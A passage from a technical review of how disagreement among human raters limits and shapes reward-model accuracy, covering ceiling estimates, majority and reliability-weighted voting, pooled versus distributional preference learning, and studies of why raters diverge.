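| Majority of a very large panel (odd number) | 0.73 | 1.00 |

In the even dataset, adding raters to a panel makes its majority more likely to match the majority of all raters. In the mixed dataset, adding raters doesn't help, because when raters are evenly split, a panel's majority is equally likely to go either way, whatever the panel's size. On the even dataset, a model with 80% accuracy would be close to the ceiling if it were scored against a single rater's label, but far below the ceiling if it were scored against the majority of five raters.

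Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, warns against mixing up these targets and adds another, the full distribution of labels. For this target, the model predicts probabilities and is scored with the same logarithmic penalty that reward models minimize in training. The lowest average penalty any model can reach is 0.37 for the mixed dataset and 0.44 for the even one, so the mixed dataset is now the more predictable of the two. The order reverses because accuracy counts a pair that splits raters evenly as half an error, while a model that correctly assigns it 50% incurs only a moderate logarithmic penalty, and none on the unanimous pairs.

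The ceiling changes again if the model knows whose label it has to predict. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe this as a game. A player picks one of two responses, and then a randomly chosen user judges the pick. If P is the probability that a particular user prefers the first response, the player's best expected score is max(average P, 1 − average P). If the player learns who the user is before picking, the best expected score is the average of max(P, 1 − P) over users, and

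average of max(P, 1 − P) ≥ max(average P, 1 − average P)

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, a model that doesn't know who is judging can be right at most 51% of the time. If each person's preference is firm, a model that knows those preferences can always be right. But if every person would choose the first response with probability 0.51, knowing who is judging doesn't help. To benefit from firm differences between raters, a model needs to identify the raters and learn their preferences, which rater-aware reward models attempt to do.

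The limits derived earlier also apply to a known rater if we replace pairwise agreement with test-retest agreement t, as long as raters do not simply remember their first answers. The ceiling for a known rater is then between t and (1 + √(2t − 1))/2. For the two raters in the earlier example, who agree 70% of the time, the ceiling against a random label is between 0.70 and 0.82.

| Test-retest agreement | Ceiling for a known rater | Gain from knowing the rater |
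|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 to 0.97 | 13 to 27 percentage points |
| 72% | 0.72 to 0.83 | At most 10 percentage points |

The variance of P among raters judging the same pair is (t − a)/2 on average. The gain can't exceed the square root of that, which is where the 10-point limit in the last row comes from. If test-retest agreement is barely higher than pairwise agreement, a rater-aware model has little to learn.

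### Ceilings on human accuracy

Some questions have a right answer that the researchers do not know. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use only human labels to test whether a model is more accurate than people on such questions. They derive an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, they call the model superhuman.

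Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when another is right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Annotators' average accuracy is then at most about the square root of their average agreement. For example, if average agreement is 0.73, average accuracy is at most about √0.73 ≈ 0.85.

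The strict version of the limit also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit from 0.85 to 0.91 when there are three annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore mainly use a version that leaves out self-agreement, an approximation that gets more accurate with more annotators.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote. This also requires that, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

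Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions by asking ten annotators which color or shape was most common in images with known answers, and both assumptions held. For colors, an annotator was right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right. On a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, the approximate human limit was 0.879 and the best model's lower limit was 0.919, and the researchers were more than 99.9% confident that the model was superhuman. On a two-way test of whether film reviews were positive, the best model scored 0.971 against a human limit of 0.939, but they were only 62% confident because the test had fewer items.

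The method carries over poorly to preference labels. Some comparisons, such as those between poems, may have no right answer. Even when a right answer exists, a reward model learns from the same kind of raters whose labels later test it. If most raters are wrong because they share a bias, such as favoring long responses, the model will usually be wrong too. That violates the assumption behind the lower limit on the model's accuracy. The square root of agreement is an upper limit only on people's accuracy, so a model that knew every right answer could exceed it.

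### Why a few votes make the ceiling look too high

Averaging the majority's share of the votes on each pair overestimates the ceiling, because it treats whichever side happens to get more votes as the more popular one. With one label per pair, for example, the majority share is always 100%.

Suppose five raters label each pair by tossing a coin. On average, they split 5–0 on 2 of every 32 pairs, 4–1 on 10 and 3–2 on 20. The average majority share is (2 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6)/32 = 0.69, although no model can predict the tosses with better than 0.50 accuracy. The average share would be 0.75 with three raters, 0.62 with ten and still 0.56 with 50.

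Pairwise agreement does not have this problem, since it averages 50% for raters who choose at random, however many there are. With five votes per pair, the average majority shares for the mixed and even datasets are nearly the same (0.83 and 0.85), even though the true ceilings are 0.73 and 0.84.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, prove that the bias disappears as the number of labels per item grows. With m labels on each of n items, it is at most

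1/(2√m) + √(log(2n√m)/(2m))

This helps little when panels are small. With five labels on each of 1,000 pairs, the formula gives an error limit above 1, which rules nothing out because an accuracy can't be off by more than 1.

### Testing two reported ceilings

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected professional designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs. Two groups of five designers compared the outputs of four image models on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts, with six pairs per prompt, for a total of 4,320 pairs. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

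Zhu and colleagues report two accuracy ceilings for a model that predicts the panel's vote. They describe the lower one, 0.741, as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula computes the average share of the five designers who voted with the majority, so it includes the designer's own vote. For a pair with a 3–2 vote, it gives 0.60. Without the designer's own vote, the three designers in the majority each face a 2–2 tie, and the other two each face a 3–1 majority against them. If a tie counts as half right, the correct figure for these pairs is 0.30, and the overall figure falls from 0.741 to 0.60.

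The other reported ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a perfect model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on 3–2 pairs. But five raters choosing at random would also split 5–0 or 4–1 on 12 of every 32 pairs, on average.

| Measure | Designers | Five coin-tossing raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average majority share | 0.741 | 0.688 |
| All 5–0 and 4–1 pairs right, half of 3–2 pairs | 0.767 | 0.688 |
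| One designer against the other four | 0.602 | 0.500 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.576 | 0.500 |

Most of the gap between 0.50 and the two reported ceilings would therefore exist even if the designers had no shared preferences. Zhu and colleagues give the average majority share under random voting as 0.625, but the probabilities in their appendix give 0.6875. With the correct value, the designers' lead over chance falls from about 12 percentage points to 5.

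With pairwise agreement of 0.576, the highest accuracy a model can reach against one random designer's label is between 0.58 and 0.695. Both reported figures are too high for that target. The ceiling is probably in the upper part of this range, because the designers' votes resemble those of an even dataset. At this level of agreement, votes would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on about 17%, 39% and 45% of pairs in an even dataset, and about 20%, 27% and 53% in a mixed one.

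The two ceilings are meant for predicting the majority vote of five designers, and for that target the same level of agreement allows a ceiling as high as 0.83. Zhu and colleagues advise treating any accuracy above 0.78 as a probable sign of leaked test data or wrong labels. This may be too strict, since a good model could do better than chance on pairs where the designers split 3–2. Zhu and colleagues' own model was right on 60% of those pairs.

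That model, a small network trained on the designers' choices, reached an overall accuracy of 0.611. Zhu and colleagues place it about 13 points below a single designer, but it is about level with a single designer if we use the corrected figure of 0.60. The comparison is approximate because the model had to predict the majority of five designers, while each designer had to predict the majority of the other four. The model still has obvious room to improve, as it was right on only 65% of the unanimous pairs.

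Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers do not fall into opposing camps. Their evidence is that majority votes rarely form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles occurred for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. But two camps with opposite tastes would not produce cycles either, because the larger camp would win every vote and the results would simply follow its ranking. Each designer ranked each set of images only once, so the data can't show how much higher a model's maximum accuracy would be if it knew which designer's choices it was predicting.

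### Correcting the bias

Inoshita's correction uses the whole dataset to interpret the votes on each item, an approach called empirical Bayes. It first estimates how common different patterns of opinion are, such as near-unanimity or a split between two emotions. This estimate is a prior, a starting expectation about any new item. The method then combines the prior with an item's actual votes to get a range of plausible vote shares among all potential raters, and averages the largest share over that range.

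For example, suppose we have learned that 46% of the pairs in the mixed dataset are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses. A 4–1 or 3–2 vote can only come from a coin-toss pair, so the ceiling for that pair is 0.50, even though the majority share is 0.80 or 0.60. A 5–0 vote comes from a unanimous pair 93% of the time and from a coin-toss pair 7% of the time, so its ceiling is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.97. Averaged over all pairs, the true ceiling is 0.73, while the majority share is 0.83.

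Inoshita tested the correction on simulated datasets with seven emotion categories, in which the lowest possible error rate was 0.261. Estimates of this rate that used the raw vote shares were too low by 0.072 with three votes per item and by 0.044 with five. After the correction, the average bias was 0.001 with three votes and 0.003 with five. The test favored the correction because the simulated opinions followed the same kind of distribution that the correction assumes. Even so, the corrected estimates' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three votes and 89% with five.

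On real data, estimates of the lowest possible error depend heavily on the method. GoEmotions is a public dataset of texts labeled for emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With its labels grouped into seven categories, the lowest possible error is estimated at 0.258 if one takes the votes at face value, which tends to underestimate it, and at 0.391 with an estimator that tends to overestimate it. A widely used classifier has an error of 0.388, which is 13 percentage points above the first estimate and about equal to the second.

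Inoshita also splits each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier, so that the same votes don't determine both. The only conclusion that held across all the methods was that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

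## The case for averaging disagreement away

Researchers who favor averaging treat most disagreement between raters as error. One rater overlooks a factual mistake, another is tired and a third misreads the prompt. If these lapses are independent, they tend to cancel out over many labels, and a reward model trained on those labels learns the preferences the raters share. This works even with one label per pair, because the model averages over similar pairs.

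A single ranking also suits the product, because a developer usually releases one assistant with one default behavior. When there is no record of a new user's tastes, the best guess about what they would choose is whatever most people choose.

Pooled labels are also cheap to collect, because developers don't need rater IDs, repeated judgments or a second rater for each pair. They give stable estimates because the model learns from every rater's labels. If 40 raters each give 1,000 labels, a pooled reward model learns from all 40,000, while a model of how one rater departs from the consensus has only that rater's 1,000.

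The case for averaging is strongest when most disagreement comes from occasion noise, which is variation in the same rater's judgments from one occasion to another. If most of it arises because raters consistently prefer different responses, more labels give a more precise estimate of the average taste, but they can't show that the average taste is the right target.

### Majority votes and weighted votes

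Suppose one response in each pair is truly better and each rater recognizes it 70% of the time. If raters err independently, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, the majority of five 84%, and the majority of nine 90%. Majority voting does not remove errors that raters share, such as a common bias toward longer responses.

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable raters. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. If there are only two labels and the rater is equally likely to mislabel either one, the table reduces to one number, the rater's accuracy.

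For example, suppose three raters have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of A are now

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so A is better with probability 80%, although B won the vote.

Nobody knows the accuracies at the start, so the method estimates them together with the true labels:

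1. Take the majority votes as provisional true labels.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones to estimate that rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label, as in the example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This requires raters to overlap. With one label per pair, there is nothing to compare a rater's labels with.

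The method also defines reliability as agreement with the consensus, so a careful rater with unusual tastes gets the same low score as a careless one. A rater whose tastes are the reverse of everyone else's might have an estimated accuracy of 10%. The method would then treat this person's vote for B as evidence for A, multiplying the odds of A by nine. That makes sense if the rater has mixed up the buttons, but not if the rater prefers B.

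### An experiment with reliability weights

Huang and colleagues tested a version of this method on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, with about four labels each, from 227 raters. The part of HelpSteer2 that preserves individual raters' labels has 11,824 pairs but no rater IDs, so the researchers treated the first labels on all pairs as one rater's, the second labels as another's, and so on, although each set may have come from several people.

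After estimating the true labels and removing probable ties, they gave more weight in training to pairs with more agreement. The weight depends on the entropy H of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

This formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote among equally reliable raters 0.59, and an even split 0.50, so an evenly split pair keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one. All four raters of one MultiPref pair preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, so that pair counted heavily. A pair of answers about how to keep food warm divided the raters and counted less.

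Huang and colleagues compared reliability weighting with a baseline that gave all raters equal votes and all pairs equal weight. They trained two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, IPO and SimPO. They then measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of older GPT-4 models, using three scores from two benchmarks. Reliability weighting did better than the baseline in 32 of the 36 comparisons.

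| Training method | Comparisons improved | Statistically significant gains | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10 of 12 | 4 | +1.4 |
| IPO | 10 of 12 | 1 | +0.9 |
| SimPO | 12 of 12 | 10 | +8.3 |

Some of the large SimPO gains occur where ordinary SimPO had made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's raw win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%, and reliability weighting raised it only to 25.6%. For the other two methods, the typical benefit is about one percentage point.

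The reliability estimates mattered more than the weights on pairs. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the full method raised the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from a baseline of 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the weights on pairs reduced the score to 45.4%, while removing the reliability estimates reduced it to 42.5%, below the baseline.

It is less clear that better labels caused the gain. The reliability estimates classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the equal vote, so the method also trained on 19% fewer pairs. To test whether removing doubtful data would have been enough, Huang and colleagues dropped the labels that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. This removed only 4% of the labels but produced about half of the full gain, raising the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%. A fairer test would have removed as many closely contested pairs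 as the full method did. The benchmarks also don't show whether the new assistants suited raters in the minority better or worse.

### More raters or more pairs

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several labels on each pair or spread them over more pairs. Suppose we want to estimate an average over the whole dataset, such as how often raters prefer the longer response. If the variance between pairs is V and the variance between labels on the same pair is W, an average over n pairs with k raters each has a sampling variance of

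(V + W/k) / n

With a total budget of B = n × k labels, this equals (k × V + W)/B, which is smallest when k is 1. In the earlier numerical example, pairs accounted for 19% of the variance in choices and everything else for 81%. Five labels per pair would then give 5 × 0.19 + 0.81 = 1.76 times the variance of the same number of labels on different pairs. The calculation assumes that every label costs the same and comes from a different rater.

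Training a reward model is a similar problem, because the model has to learn general patterns from many pairs. Work from 2014 by Lin, Mausam and Weld likewise suggests that labeling more items once each helps training more than labeling fewer items repeatedly.

The best choice can be different for a test set. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulated ratings to study how many items and ratings a statistical test needs to tell two models apart. The ratings resembled those in two datasets of toxic and offensive text. One simulated model drew its ratings from the same distribution as the human raters, and the other was a slightly distorted copy.

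Whether a fixed budget was better spent on more items or more raters per item depended on the score. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the humans' mean rating, it helped to have many ratings on fewer items, in some cases as many as 100 per item. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference. More items with fewer raters worked better when the score was the share of items on which one model came closer to the humans than the other.

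A reward model's accuracy is also a count of successes, so it probably behaves more like the second score. The exact numbers do not carry over, because a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. In the simulations, each model gave as many ratings per item as the human panel did, so a larger panel also averaged out the models' own randomness.

For training, collecting one label each for many pairs is a sensible default. Reliability weighting, estimates of rater agreement and tests against a majority vote require several labels on some pairs, but a developer can collect these in a smaller, separate set.

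### What a pooled reward model averages

Averaging may not be neutral, because it can mean several things when raters have different tastes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a passing mood.

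A reward model trained on pooled labels provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the alternatives. This holds if labels are unlimited, pairs are chosen uniformly at random and the model can give each response any score. At the best fit, the predicted win rates for each response add up to the same total as that response's actual win rates, so a response with a higher average win rate must get a higher score.

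Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, but a pooled reward model gives B the highest score. The model predicts that 37% of raters prefer A to B (the true figure is 55%), 73% prefer A to C (55%), and 82% prefer B to C (100%). All three predictions are wrong, but each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its two comparisons, exactly matches the true average.

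The fitted ranking matches 67% of the labels. Ranking A first, B second and C third would match 70%, which is the accuracy ceiling for this example. A pooled reward model can therefore fall below the ceiling even with unlimited data, because training minimizes the logarithmic penalty rather than the number of wrong predictions.

The winner also depends on which responses the developers include. If they compare only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. If they add C, which nobody prefers to B, and draw the two responses in each pair independently, B wins once C makes up more than 10% of the draws. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a related difference from ordinary elections, which have a fixed list of candidates. An assistant can produce a vast number of responses, and the likely ones change during training.

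Raters can also exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favor A falsely ranked C above B, A would win with an average win rate of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B. Paid raters who see isolated pairs have little reason or opportunity to do this, but an organized group of users might.

B may be the right choice, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. Whether B would satisfy people more than A depends on how strong their preferences are, which the rankings don't measure.

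### Choices hide strength of feeling

Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone chooses the response they value more, A wins 60 to 40. But B has a higher mean value, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, compared with 0.60 for A. If the assistant gave B instead of A, the majority would each lose only 0.1, while everyone else would gain 1.

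The same vote could also come from the opposite situation. If the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40% value A at 0.9 and B at 1, the mean values are 0.96 for A and 0.40 for B. No analysis of the votes can distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of mean values from such choices, even with unlimited data.

Their more realistic example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. A pooled reward model would learn to leave it out, greatly harming the students who need the grant.

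Averaging puts responses in the order of their mean values if raters' departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as with ordinary random error. This condition fails if some responses are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated such a case with responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response numbered below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. A response above 0.8 was worth twice its number half the time and nothing otherwise, so its mean value was still its number. Response 0.9 therefore has a higher mean value than response 0.7, but its average win rate is about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for response 0.7. The pooled model scored the divisive responses too low.

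A rule based on win rates may sometimes be desirable because it limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to those people could be dangerous.

Inconsistent choices can also reveal some of the missing information. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to that person's values multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more sharply choices respond to differences in value. If β is 10, the 60% who value A only slightly more choose it 73% of the time, while the other 40% almost never do. A then loses with 44% of all votes, which is the better result for mean value. A wins only if β is above about 16. Occasion noise, usually a nuisance, helps here because people choose less consistently when they care less.

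### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this model of choice to calculate how bad the result can be. They define distortion as the best achievable mean value divided by the mean value a training method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best mean value, and a distortion of 2 means it could achieve only half of it. In the example above, choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.57.

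The bounds assume that every value lies between 0 and 1, that each rater chooses in this way according to their own values, and that there are unlimited raters. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors a reward model makes when generalizing to new prompts.

Some loss is unavoidable. Take β = 5, and suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% still often do. The other responses tie with each other, so every comparison is close to 50–50, even though the special response has a mean value of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. With one comparison per rater, no method can find the special response.

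In the worst case, this loss is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion with a pooled reward model is at most the square of this number if nothing limits how far the assistant can move from its starting version.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case that no method can avoid | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
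| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is small, raters are inconsistent and even the worst case is mild. As β grows, the worst case for the pooled model is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable loss. The same bounds apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many users' votes.

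Pooled training can do much worse when developers penalize an assistant for moving far from its starting version, as they do in practice. Suppose most comparisons include a response C that the majority loves. The majority likes response A a little and response B not at all, while a tiny minority loves only B. A and B both usually lose to C, but B can win slightly more often because its few supporters always choose it, while A's many supporters almost always choose C. B then scores higher than A, although A has a far higher mean value. If the starting assistant almost never produces C, the penalty prevents it from learning to do so, and training moves it towards B.

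In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can be unlimited even for a fixed β if developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently. These constructions depend on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the assistant tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match. That case is closer to the common practice of collecting labels on the assistant's own responses.

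All of these bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

### Improvements that keep the labels pooled

Researchers can address some of these problems without modeling individual raters. One option is to change the voting rule, as Nash learning from human feedback does. It doesn't give each response a single score, and instead treats training as a game between two versions of the assistant. It looks for a version whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other version that the penalty allows. In the three-response example, this would choose A, which wins every majority vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level in the table, with or without a restriction on how far the assistant can move. It still can't recover how strongly people feel when the votes don't contain that information,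 so if people always choose what they value more, it also picks A in the 60–40 example.

Another option is to ask raters how much better one response is than the other, on a scale from 0 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). In the 60–40 example, the majority might answer 0.75 (A is slightly better) and the minority 0. The average grade is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, which is below 0.5 and so favors B, the response with the higher mean value.

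This works only if the grades measure strength of feeling. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Their theory assumes that the average grade equals the true share of people who prefer it, as when a crowd's guesses about an ox's weight average out to nearly the right answer. In the 60–40 example, an accurate average grade would be 0.60, and A would still win.

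Even so, graded labels can make training more efficient. In experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues, switching from two-level to five-level labels raised a small Llama model's accuracy on an outside benchmark from 76.7% to 81.0%, and a Gemma model's from 82.4% to 85.8%. On data similar to the training set, the gains were less than half a percentage point. A larger reward model generated all the labels, so the simulated raters satisfied the theory's assumption by design.

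*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses human grades on a seven-level scale and learns from the data how large a score difference corresponds to each grade. With one base model and dataset, the method made 282 errors on a benchmark, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage over simpler ways of using the same grades was less consistent. Its best version had the highest average on that benchmark in three of six combinations of dataset and base model.

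*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also reports that people preferred models trained on feedback about the strength of preferences. But raters may use a scale differently, and one person's "much better" can be another's "slightly better". A developer who averages the grades assumes they mean the same thing to everyone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a third option, distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model on the same pooled labels but has it estimate a range of possible values for each response instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean and a variance for each response, and another estimates probabilities for a set of possible values. A large spread suggests that something outside the model's input affects how people judge the response.

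They tested both versions on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful response for half of the labels and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward models were not given information about which question a rater had answered. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

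| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average value | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious value | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of values, average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
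| Set of values, cautious value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious value is the first percentile of a response's estimated range, so a response with a wide range scores badly even if its average is high. The improvement came entirely from this rule, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they used average values. Caution is appropriate when raters disagree about harm, but the same rule would favor bland poems that nobody dislikes.

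The method also estimates how much of the variation in values the responses explain. The version that uses means and variances gave a share of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The combined share was correctly lower, since raters were answering different questions. But the other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the model. The unexplained variation also includes occasion noise, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context. A low share can therefore indicate that raters disagree, but not whether they would disagree in the same way if they rated the responses again.

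## The case for modeling disagreement

If raters consistently prefer different responses, their disagreement contains information about the raters and the task, and averaging discards it. Researchers who label text made this argument long before companies trained chatbots on preference labels. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty disputed the idea that every item has one correct label in their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that labels often vary because people genuinely disagree, because the task is subjective or because several answers are plausible. Treating this variation as noise affects the data, the model and the evaluation.

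Work on pluralistic alignment applies the argument to AI assistants that serve people with different values. A 2024 roadmap by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describes assistants that could cover the range of reasonable answers in one response, take on a particular person's perspective, or give each answer about as often as people do. For any of these goals, a developer needs to know how much raters differ or what a particular rater would choose, which can't be recovered from a single average score per response.

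### Why raters prefer different responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied individual raters' labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets that Huang and colleagues later used to test reliability weighting. It counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different responses and at least one had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

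To find out why, they read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, counting only exact matches between sets of causes, was a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
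| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. In one example of an unclear task, the user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes how robust and scalable PostgreSQL is, and the other displays a command prompt and waits. In an example about length, two answers on whether to give a gold or silver necklace are 356 and 53 words long.

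Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. The taxonomy records how the responses differ, and the researchers inferred from those differences why the raters disagreed. No rater judged a pair twice, so someone who chose the longer necklace answer might have chosen the shorter one a week later. The researchers also excluded pairs without at least one strong preference, which removed many close comparisons, where occasion noise is probably greatest.

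The exact shares are uncertain too. Nearly all are multiples of 2%, which suggests they come from the samples of 50. If so, a share of about 40% has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

### How reward models and AI judges treat divided pairs

A reward model has to predict which new pairs of responses will divide raters before it can score those responses closer together. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings on their five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most saw a tie. When raters had strong preferences in both directions, the average difference was 1.34, closer to that for a clear winner. Training on every rater's labels instead of a combined label didn't solve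 the problem.

The results were similar for an AI judge that could declare a tie. It picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs where raters had strong opposing preferences, 73% of those where raters agreed on a winner, and 43% of those that most raters called a tie.

On divided pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. It favored refusals that suggested professional help and marked down those that plainly stated an inability to comply. For unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. Training an assistant to ask for clarification would therefore lower its score, even if many people prefer that policy.

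### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible values, is one way to represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' version also uses the strength of raters' preferences:

1. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's value.
2. From these, it calculates a normal distribution for the difference between the two values.
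3. Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into a label. Less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference.
4. Training brings the predicted probability of each label closer to the share of raters who chose it.

Suppose two responses have the same mean value. If the difference between their values has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

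A second version predicts how many raters would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if 1 and 5 are both likely. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out labels and its score for detecting divided pairs, which is the chance that it ranks a strongly divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
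|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Ordinary, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

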